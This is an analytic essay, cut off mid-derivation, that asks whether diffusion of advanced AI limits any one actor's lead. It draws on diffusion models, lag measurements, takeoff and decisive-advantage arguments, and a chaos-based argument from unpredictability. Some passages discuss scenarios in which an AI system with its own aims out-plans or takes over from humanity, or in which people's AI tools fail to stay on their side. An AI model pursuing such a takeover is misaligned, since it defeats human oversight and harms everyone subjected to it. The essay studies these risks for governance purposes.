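# Does widespread access to advanced AI limit any one actor's capability advantage?

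## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers and officials who work on AI governance disagree about how much power the most capable AI would give its holder. Some expect the holder, or the AI system itself, to pull so far ahead that nobody else could compete. Others expect the lead to shrink, because rivals will soon have models nearly as good, very many people will have AI systems working for them, and the world is too hard to predict for extra intelligence to keep adding to an advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state's reason to race for superintelligent AI (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) is the belief that it would give a decisive military advantage, and that the same belief makes the race dangerous by raising the risk of war between great powers.

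On 3 December 2026 the best publicly available model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. It scored 368 on an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time, according to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The best model that anyone could download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days before. So a small firm, a foreign ministry or a criminal gang with enough hardware could itself run a model roughly as capable as the one Anthropic's customers had been using three months earlier.

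Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that if AI begins to improve itself very fast, a lead of only months could be decisive, because months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, he goes further, claiming that with a billion automated scientists and rapidly multiplying robot factories, the leader would within years outclass any military that lacked superintelligence. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist, doubts this. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he concludes that an army with human-level AI would gain real advantages, but that they are easy to overstate and being first is worth less than people assume.

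Both men can accept the 93-day delay and still disagree about what it means. The frontier rose by about 31 points over that time, and the same delay would mean something quite different if it had risen by 300. They also disagree about whether wider access to capable AI removes the leader's advantage, which is a separate question from whether access spreads and can't be settled by measuring the delay. Everyone might have last quarter's model and still lose to the owner of this quarter's, or one company might keep the best model to itself for years and gain little power from it.

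### Measuring a lead

An actor is a company, state, group or AI system that could hold a lead over others. Its capability advantage is what it can achieve with its AI that its rivals cannot achieve with theirs. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) are public.

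The lag is the time from when the first system reaches a capability to when others can use an equal one. Raschka measures it from the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched an open-weight model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, the lag is 64 days. The 93-day figure is the age of the same capability on 3 December, and it grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Both figures exclude private models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with such models, so 64 days is a minimum.

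An absolute lead is a better result on some test. Claude Fable 5.2 has one, but its size depends on the test. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about 8% lower. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores on another index from the same firm of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 28%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads that second index only at its maximum effort setting. At the next setting down, the top models tie at 62. He also finds OpenAI's Astra 6.2 brilliant at very hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted, so a high score does not guarantee useful work.

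A relative lead shows up in results against rivals, such as contracts won, battles won, or trades closed at the other party's expense. It can be much larger or smaller than the absolute lead behind it. If two trading firms both buy the newest model on the day of its release, each may be far better than it was five years ago, but neither has gained on the other. If one firm gets the model a week early, the absolute gap is tiny, but for that week the firm may win nearly every trade that depends on being first. Nick Bostrom makes a related point in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Copying an idea takes time and effort even when its inventor publishes it freely, so the inventor has an effective monopoly for a while, and even a short one can be enough to profit from. Weisiger describes an opposite case in war, where opponents learn to avoid being predictable, so even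 a perfect intelligence would still lose a significant part of the time.

The largest lead is what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) has a stricter definition, which requires the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. Under that definition, a single move the leader can't counter, such as a strike from a surviving nuclear submarine, would deny it the advantage. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it.

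An actor's advantage can fall anywhere between winning a market and ruling the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) describes one intermediate level, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. In a "strategic monopoly", the leader also overturns the nuclear balance and has its rivals at its mercy. Denying that AI will produce a strategic monopoly doesn't rule out subnuclear dominance, which would be bad enough for the states subjected to it.

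*Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), a reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this too strict, since a project could aim at a narrow target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what it did not produce. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that a 10,000-fold rise would still yield only a modest fraction of world output, and that a rich firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to rob everybody else. But he allowed that if AI research capacity suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them by value. Most of the disagreement is about whether such a jump can happen and whether it would take everyone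 else by surprise.

### Two versions of the question

In one version, a human group such as a company, army or government has somewhat better AI than its human rivals. Weisiger considers this case, and much of his argument depends on it. He expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting the core interests of the states that own them, because warheads are easier to hide than to find and one successful strike could do intolerable damage.

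In the other version, an AI system with its own aims faces humans who also have AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI systems will probably have their own goals, so a state that builds one to dominate its rivals may have misjudged who will end up with the advantage. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that such a system would have to beat people equipped with AI tools, which is harder than beating people as they are now.

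Widespread access gives a weaker human group tools like those of a stronger one. Against an AI system, it helps only as long as people's own AI systems stay on their side, which may not hold if those systems are copies or close relatives of the one they are supposed to check. The two versions can also overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote in a later comment on Grace's discussion that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as strategic adviser to one of them.

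### Ways of getting access

"Access" covers several arrangements, and they differ most in what happens when the owner of the best model changes its mind.

- Training one's own model. No rival can withdraw the result, though a government can choke off the chips that training needs. Tom's Hardware describes tighter American rules on renting data-centre capacity to Chinese companies, after which the Chinese developer Zhipu AI reportedly pushed back its releases.

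- Paying for a service. The owner runs the model on its own machines and answers requests over the internet. It can raise the price, weaken the product, pick its customers or cut them off overnight. In November 2026 OpenAI let only approved security customers use GPT-6 Cyber, a model that had found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

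- Downloading open weights. Once the file is out, the developer cannot call it back. It can only decline to publish the next one. Analysts at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, add that tracking where open models go and who misuses them is difficult, precisely because they are so easy to get.

- Copying or stealing. A rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation, or break in and take the weights. The owner can make both harder beforehand. It cannot make the rival forget afterwards. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that such defences, on top of the chip rules, could stretch the Chinese lag from three to six months to about nine.

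Theft matters most for the extreme scenarios. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the large AI companies probably won't soon have security good enough to stop the best-resourced state hackers. Until they do, it argues, a rival can erase a huge lead by stealing a model's weights, if it has the skill to run and improve them.

Paid services complicate the hope that wider access will even out capabilities. They give most people the best AI they can get with the shortest lag, often none after release, but they are also the only form of access that the leader can end at will. A country that relies on them may seem fully equipped in peacetime and lose its best tools in the first week of a crisis. Open and stolen weights would still work, but open weights are older and stolen weights require a successful theft.

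### Three mechanisms that might limit a lead

The first mechanism is diffusion, the spread of capable models to more actors. This happens partly because training gets cheaper, which lets more actors reach a given level of performance (the access effect) but also gives each actor more performance for the same money (the performance effect). The second is private agents, AI systems that each act for one person or organisation with that party's information and aims. A leader who tries to outwit a whole society then faces millions of capable agents defending separate interests. The third is unpredictability, which is central to Barak and Edelman's case. If nobody can foresee distant events, a superior mind gains little from planning for them.

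Discussing unpredictability requires two terms. A forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast looks, and a simple baseline is a forecast from a plain rule such as the long-run average, the base rate or "no change". Suppose a couple plan an outdoor wedding for 20 June in a town where it rains on three June days out of ten. On 19 June, at a horizon of one day, the weather service can give them a useful forecast, such as a 5% or 90% chance of rain. In March, at a horizon of about three months, it can do little better than the baseline of three in ten, which they could have found in an old almanac. Forecasting skill helps only where it beats the baseline, and in March a service with ten times the computing power would still forecast about three in ten.

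The better forecaster is still useful because it can forecast again on 18 June. A couple who can move the party indoors within an hour hardly need the March forecast. Similarly, an actor that reacts much faster than its rivals may not need long-term plans.

### What the evidence can bear on

Economic models of diffusion work out what would happen if training costs fell and spending followed an assumed pattern. They can show that falling costs do not automatically close a capability gap, but determining whether costs and spending will behave as assumed requires measurement.

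Measurements of lag and price track only the spread of access, and they cover only what companies release. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler stresses that states do not know what their competitors have developed in secret or obtained by espionage, and that technical capability rarely translates directly into strategic advantage.

Forecasting records for weather, economies, individual lives and world events show how far ahead forecasts beat the baseline. These records test the argument from unpredictability, but mostly with human forecasters and ordinary software, so a far better forecaster might extend some of those limits. They also cover only prediction, while power also comes from speed, production and force.

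Contests between unequal agents come closer to answering the second question, because they measure how often the more capable agent wins and can show whether extra resources make up for weaker play. Most of these contests are games with fixed rules, and the weaker side cannot call in allies.

We can see what a real lead brought its holder only in historical cases. The American monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945 is relevant to the version of the question in which the rivals are human, but the bomb could not design its own successor, as an AI system might. In computer security, attackers and defenders are already using AI against each other. The results there may depend as much on the peculiarities of software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw for everyone at once, as on who has the better model.

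## Models of how AI capabilities spread

Matching an existing AI model gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify images from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Better chips doubled the computation that a dollar buys roughly every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation required for that level of image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Pilz and colleagues explain why a big laboratory's lead may not shrink at the same speed.

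### Cheaper for everyone, the leader included

In one account of how AI capabilities spread, a model's performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on computation for training. The function f_h converts that money into a number of operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance, measured directly by something like the error rate on test data. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, so the same spending yields better performance over time. The formula assumes that the developer has enough training data.

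The performance effect follows directly, since a developer who spends the same sum next year gets a better model. The access effect follows too. If $10 million buys performance p today, it will buy more than p next year, and since spending less gives a weaker model, some smaller sum will then buy exactly p. Anyone who can afford the smaller sum but not $10 million gains access to p. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe had already proved both effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), and the same reasoning applies to money.

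Neither effect changes how developers rank. If more spending always produces a better model, the biggest spender will always have the best one, however cheap older models become. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large laboratory, a mid-sized company and an individual who all want to train a model with some new capability. The laboratory does so first, then the company, then the individual, and by then the laboratory's models are far better.

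In this illustration with invented numbers, performance is the base-10 logarithm of efficiency times spending. The follower spends 1 unit a year, the leader spends 10, and efficiency starts at 1 and triples each year.

| Year | Efficiency | Follower's performance | Leader's performance | Gap | Cost of the leader's year-0 performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
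| 1 | 3 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 1.43 | 2.43 | 1.00 | 0.4 |

The follower reaches the leader's starting level when efficiency has risen tenfold, which takes about 2.1 years. The performance gap never closes, because log(10E) − log(E) equals 1 at any efficiency E. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, the follower needs only one year to reach the leader's starting level. The lag has roughly halved, but the performance gap is still 1, so a shorter lag doesn't show that the leader's performance advantage has shrunk.

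The gap stays constant because of the assumption that performance grows with the logarithm of efficiency times spending. If performance grew with the square root instead, the gap would triple in two years. Pilz and colleagues present their curves only as sketches and make no claim about the slopes, so their model supports a claim about who is ahead, but not by how much.

How much better methods narrow the gap also depends on the form the improvement takes. Tucker and colleagues consider one version in which better methods multiply the value of everyone's data, as in the example above, and another in which they are equivalent to giving everyone the same amount of extra data. If a leader has 10 units of data and a follower has 1, giving each of them 9 more leaves them with 19 and 10, and the gap on the logarithmic scale falls from 1 to 0.28. Tucker and colleagues suggest this second version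 for transfer learning, where a developer starts from a model that has already learned something useful elsewhere. A freely downloadable model probably works in much the same way, helping developers with the least data the most.

### What shrinks a lead

The basic model assumes that actors can use only the AI systems they trained themselves. Dropping this false assumption helps the followers. When Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, anyone who downloaded them avoided the cost of training. A thief who copies a laboratory's weights avoids it too. In the example, either event immediately moves the follower from 0 to 1.

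But if the follower can't improve the stolen model, its capability stays at 1 while the leader's grows, and after 2.1 years the gap returns to its pre-theft size of 1. To avoid falling behind again, the follower has to keep copying or learn to build on what it copied.

Something like this is probably already happening. With efficiency tripling each year, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag would imply that the leader spent only about 20% more than Moonshot, the model's Chinese developer. The true gap in spending is very likely larger. If so, either Moonshot is drawing on other people's models and methods, or the test scores understate how far ahead the leader is.

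Performance ceilings also favour followers. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a laboratory with a thousand times the budget has almost nothing left to gain there. If the example had a ceiling of 3, the leader would reach it after 4.2 years and the follower after 6.3, closing the gap. The ceiling may be practical rather than technical. For example, an application that only has to recognise a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing from a model that also understands rare words.

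Tucker and colleagues warn that the last gains below a performance ceiling can be worth more than the much larger gains before them. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% removes nine in ten errors, and a face-recognition system may need that improvement before a shop can let customers pay with it. A leader can therefore lose nearly all its measured advantage and still keep a market. Nobody knows where the ceilings lie for research or military planning, or whether current systems are anywhere near them.

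Money matters less in some specialised fields. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, needed about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Spending on chips is therefore a less reliable guide to which countries or firms lead in such fields.

### What widens a lead

The model also assumes that each developer's spending stays constant. In fact, the leaders' budgets have grown much faster than other developers'. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. If the leader in the example doubles its spending every two years while the follower's budget stays flat, the follower's lag grows from 2.1 years to 3.4 after four years, and the gap grows from 1 to 1.6. No company can double its budget indefinitely, but it can do so for long enough to matter.

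Better methods also spread unevenly. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that new algorithms now spread mainly when employees change companies or when a rival makes the same discovery. If private methods let the leader's efficiency grow fourfold a year while everyone else's triples, the gap widens by about an eighth of a unit each year even if budgets stay flat. Some leaders also design their own chips, which they get earlier and at lower cost than others do.

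A leader may also profit out of proportion to its performance. In a winner-takes-all market, a company's rank matters more than the absolute quality of its product, and Tucker and colleagues observe that an improvement shared by all companies doesn't change their ranking. Once a company has won the market, it can stay on top even after losing its technical edge. In 2023, for example, Google was building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which gives customers a reason to stay even if a rival's chatbot is as good. Larger companies also gain more from the same improvement. An algorithm that makes users 5% more active earns far more for a company with a billion users than for one with a million.

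In zero-sum contests, a small advantage can be enough to win everything, as when a trading firm gets a new model a week before its rival. Litigation and much of war work similarly. Widespread access does little to limit the leader's advantage in these contests, since a follower with last year's best model may lose as surely as one with a model from five years ago.

### What a lag of some months is worth

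The leader's advantage in capability is roughly the lag multiplied by the pace of progress. In the first version of the example, performance rises by 0.48 a year and the lag is 2.1 years, so the gap is about 1, and the leader has the equivalent of ten times the follower's resources. If progress sped up to one unit a year and the lag stayed at 2.1 years, the gap would be 2.1, and the leader would have the equivalent of about 125 times the follower's resources.

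Whether the lag would stay fixed depends on what causes it. If the leader is ahead because it spends more, and faster progress reaches everyone, the capability gap stays the same and the lag shrinks. If the follower is behind because copying takes a certain time, say six months to hire people, get chips and work out what the leader did, the lag may barely change while the capability gap grows much larger.

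Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives numbers for the second case. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures AI capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, AI speeds up AI research, and the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Gan's equations imply that the leader covers about a tenth of the scale in the first six months and about 70% in the last six. A rival six months behind would therefore trail by about 0.1 at the six-month mark and about 0.7 at the end.

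Catching up can take a follower more or less time than the length of its lag. In Gan's model the follower advances through its own research and by absorbing a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it absorbs less as the gap narrows. A follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's work needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. With as much computation as the leader, it would need 4.4 months. Gan takes the lag and the distance to be covered from a scenario and assumes other values, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not empirical estimates.

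### Would self-improving AI make a short lead decisive?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the best-known argument that one project could pull far ahead of the rest. In his model, the speed at which a system gets smarter depends on optimisation power, the effort and skill that go into improving it, and on recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Past a crossover point the AI supplies most of it, and each improvement makes it better at producing the next. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, says he also expects recalcitrance to fall, and so thinks a fast or medium takeoff is likely, though he doesn't exclude a slow one. If the takeoff is shorter than the time separating the first two projects, the first completes its takeoff before the second begins.

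*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives the strong form of the claim, that even a small lead at the crossover would become insurmountable. In a footnote, Pilz and colleagues allow for a weaker form, in which a leader whose models can research chips and algorithms could use more and better automated researchers to raise its efficiency further.

AI may become harder to improve as it advances, which would make it harder for a leader to pull away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "persistent bottleneck" position, in which basic constraints limit progress no matter how much of the research AI does. It also notes that data on the automation of AI research remain scarce. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI may improve in many small steps, none large enough to let the owner of the newer system dominate the owner of the previous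 one. If each step at the frontier also takes more resources than the last, catching up takes fewer than pulling ahead.

#### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 post that an actor could gain a decisive lead without an intelligence explosion. During and after the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead would plausibly have been enough to conquer the world. If AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and a company that kept its discoveries to itself might hold one for a few years. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, also by Kokotajlo, restates this argument and then withdraws a key step of it.

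He argued that it is a mistake to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If every project relies on its own discoveries, the leader and its rival are like two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research that its rivals can also read, its lead in ideas grows only a little as progress accelerates, while its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Holding a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

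A commenter asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If it does, an acceleration that everyone shares doesn't help the leader, because it shortens both the lead required in months and the lead the leader has. The leader benefits only from acceleration that others don't share. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. He reported that Christiano found such an advantage plausible for major nations but not for companies, and replied that a company might take over a government instead of fighting one.

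#### Two models from 2026

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a condition for AI research to speed itself up. He multiplies the boost that better AI gives to research by the share that survives testing and other bottlenecks, then divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. Within a single research approach, progress eventually becomes so hard that the number falls below 1 again, so a burst of self-improvement can end by itself. The development cycle also limits its speed. With a value of 2, a gain can at most double each time the laboratory builds a successor. A laboratory with a three-month lead and a three-month cycle has time for one round before its rival starts.

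Burtsev also shows that laboratories that learn from each other can speed up together even when none could do so alone. If two identical laboratories each have a feedback value of 0.7 from their own work and 0.5 from the other's, the total is 1.2, which is above 1, so both accelerate. But a small difference between them changes at a rate that depends on 0.7 minus 0.5, which is far below 1, so the difference fades. A lead reinforces itself only if a laboratory's feedback from its own work exceeds its feedback from its rival's work by more than 1. Bostrom's scenario requires this stronger condition, and evidence that AI is speeding up AI research in general doesn't establish it.

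*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, reaches a more alarming result. It simulates a leading and a following economic bloc, in which better AI leads to wider use, which generates data that improve the AI and income that pays for more chips. The two blocs converged in only about a fifth of the simulated runs. The leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how fast investment responded.

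Those percentages depend heavily on the numbers Sytsma fed in. The technology gap reinforced itself in 96% of the 100-fold cases, and about five-eighths of the range he sampled for that feedback is positive. When chips are plentiful, a gap can also widen without this feedback if the strength of learning from use times the strength with which better AI spreads through the economy exceeds the product of the two rates at which gaps normally close. He drew both strengths evenly from 0 to 1, admitting that they have no empirical precedent. About two-thirds of those draws give a product above 0.11, the highest that the product of the two closing rates can reach in his ranges. He also notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

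In Sytsma's model, the follower can restrict the leader's access to chips and infrastructure once the leader's income is five times its own. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the 100-fold gap in 68% of cases where wider use and reinvestment drove the gap, but in only 6% of cases where AI was improving itself.

#### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country could come to dominate others through economic growth, without conquering anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) assumes that AI and robots would let an economy turn output into more labour, and labour into more output, so growth would keep accelerating. If two countries followed the same accelerating curve without trading or copying each other, and one started twice as large as the other, it would be six times as large by the time it had grown fivefold. The smaller country would still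 be the same number of years behind, as in Kokotajlo's motorway analogy.

Trade is the first obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. So the leader needs more than half of world output. Forethought thinks it might get there, since Britain's share rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. A country that cut off trade would also lose supplies it can't make itself, such as chip-making machines, but it might accept a few bad months if its output were doubling every year.

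Copying is the harder obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest, and Forethought finds this objection fairly convincing. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems to places with factories and workers. If an American AI teaches workers in a German plant to build better robots, both the robots and the machines that will build the next ones are in Germany. Forethought's "lightly held" conclusion is that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks this would most likely happen through an American-led bloc that excludes authoritarian states.

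Forethought's essay also considers whether one company could come to own more than the rest of the world. A firm with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery would have to double that machinery every month for nine months to pass the roughly $400 trillion the rest of the world owns. Forethought thinks this is unlikely immediately after human-level AI, when it expects a doubling to take about a year. A later note describes it as more plausible once AI has improved itself much further.

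A LessWrong reply under the title *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying will get much harder. Once AI systems replace human researchers, there will be no employees to bribe or hire away, and a laboratory with much better AI should be able to keep hackers out. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and the others neither attacked it nor imposed a severe embargo.

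But much copying does not require espionage. Forethought points out that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a single graph, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also distil any model that is for sale and take apart any robot they can buy. To prevent this, a leader has to stop selling, and foreign customers can then turn to its competitors.

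## The argument that unpredictability limits superior intelligence

A leader that kept its best AI to itself would still have to turn better thinking into better results. Barak and Edelman doubt that this works well over long periods. In their 2022 essay, they argue against the "loss of control" scenario, in which an AI system with its own aims defeats humanity by out-planning it. They grant that a single system may one day far outperform everyone alive today in many fields. They expect such a system to be a much better engineer than any person, but only slightly better, if at all, at running a company or a country for years.

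### The argument step by step

The central claim is that extra skill at processing information pays less and less as the horizon lengthens. It rests on three premises:

1. The further ahead anyone tries to predict the results of an action, the more uncertain those results are.
2. Beyond some horizon, even the best forecaster can't beat a simple baseline, which almost anyone can use.
3. Long-term strategy depends on predictions beyond that horizon.

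If all three hold, extra intelligence helps most over the short and medium term and adds little to long-term strategy. Barak and Edelman warn that they state their claims more confidently than the evidence allows, though they think the claims are more likely true than false.

The couple planning a June wedding in March are an example of the second premise, since skill could add little to a forecast that far ahead. Very short horizons can leave little room for skill too. Any shopkeeper can guess that tomorrow's sales will be close to today's, but an analyst who studies prices, rivals and local wages may forecast next quarter's much better than the shopkeeper can. Skill helps most at horizons between these extremes. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work on questions in a "Goldilocks zone" between those a rule of thumb can answer and those nobody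 can.

In the essay, whether a goal is long-term depends on the number of people involved and the complexity of the task as well as on time. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and choosing stocks for next week are short-term goals, while raising a company's value over a decade is a long-term one. A bridge may stand for a century, but engineers can test its design before construction, whereas a company can test a ten-year strategy only by following it.

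The same difference affects training. Suppose an AI system learns by trial and error and gets a reward only at the end of a series of actions. If each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, the system will get through 10 actions about 60% of the time but through 100 actions only about 0.6% of the time, so in a long series it will almost never reach the reward. This was less of a problem for AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, because it could return to a position and try another move, which nobody can do with a war. Better training methods may overcome this obstacle, but they can't make an unpredictable event predictable, so the three premises matter more to the argument.

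### What Swedish army tests show about leaders

Barak and Edelman support their claim that long-term jobs need less cognitive skill with Swedish figures from Dal Bó and colleagues, which show how men in various elite occupations had scored on army entrance exams. They count mayors, members of parliament and chief executives as people who make long-horizon decisions.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
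|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

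Doctors score higher on these tests than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. If the skill the tests measure were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. They doubt that companies are hiring the wrong people, because firms paying so much would be unlikely to keep making that mistake.

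But this table could also appear if firms are choosing well. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), the research group AI Impacts points out that any trade-off between intelligence and another useful trait, such as charisma, would explain the same pattern. For example, if sixteen independent traits, including the tested ability, mattered equally for running a large company, and boards hired from the top 0.1% of people on the total, their hires would average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait. This is almost exactly the Swedish figure for heads of large companies. Yet in this example, an extra point of cognitive ability always helps as much as an extra point of any other trait, however high the score already is.

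The arithmetic also partly supports Barak and Edelman. A candidate who was average on the other fifteen traits would need a cognitive score more than 13 standard deviations above the mean to match the usual hire. Cognitive ability alone would be a poor way to get the top job, though an AI with that much of it might not be average on the other traits.

Other features of the table weaken the inference from Swedish leaders to AI. Chief executives of larger companies have higher scores, which would be odd if intelligence mattered less for more far-reaching decisions. Doctors and lawyers also have to pass years of examinations, which favour people who do well on tests. And because the table covers only humans, it can't show what would happen to a company run by something far outside the human range.

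### The horizon of a chaotic system

The mathematics of chaos gives the first two premises much firmer support than the Swedish table gives the conclusion. Take two copies of a system that start in almost the same state, separated by a tiny distance δ₀. If the system is chaotic, the distance between them grows exponentially, so that after a time t it is

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt).

The symbol λ (lambda) is the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast small differences grow. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which a difference grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A forecaster who measures the starting state with an error of δ₀ is in the position of someone watching the wrong copy. The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ (delta), the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. If T is the time when that happens, then Δ = δ₀ e^(λT). Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives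 the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) notes that reducing the initial uncertainty extends the prediction horizon only logarithmically. Halving the initial error adds about 0.69 Lyapunov times, and adding the same amount again requires halving the error again. Besides measurement, errors also arise because theories are approximate, computers round their numbers, and no system is completely isolated from its surroundings.

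How soon this matters depends on λ. AI Impacts gives a Lyapunov time of typically under a second for chaotic activity in neurons. It thinks the figure is unlikely to be below 100,000 years for the churning of the Earth's mantle, which may also be chaotic, so chaos there hardly restricts predictions on a human timescale. Every chaotic system has a prediction horizon, but it might be seconds away or longer than recorded history.

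Even very precise measurement lets us predict only slightly further ahead when the Lyapunov time is short. If the Lyapunov time is one second, a scientist whose initial measurement error is a billionth of the largest tolerable error can predict about 21 seconds ahead.

Applying the formula to companies and governments is harder. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that they mean only that small initial differences matter a great deal in real systems, not that these systems meet every formal requirement for chaos. AI Impacts notes that many complicated systems seem unpredictable but are hard to prove chaotic. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in a passage that Kaj Sotala quotes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been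 female. Their example makes it easy to believe that history is sensitive to tiny changes, but it doesn't provide the value of λ needed to calculate whether political forecasts stop being useful after a month or after ten years.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Pinball is simple enough to calculate. Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, considers only the three round disks at the top of the board and asks how long a player could keep the ball bouncing between them. He removes friction and slope, so the ball moves in straight lines at constant speed. The disks have a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps L between them are 5 cm wide.

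Suppose the ball's path would miss the centre of a disk by a distance b. The ball hits the disk at an angle θ to the line that runs straight out from the surface, where b = R sin θ. If the player's aim is off by a small amount db, the angle changes by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so its new direction is off by 2dθ. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is at least 2L dθ from where the player expected it. Because cos θ is never more than 1, the new error is at least

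(2L/R) db = 5 db.

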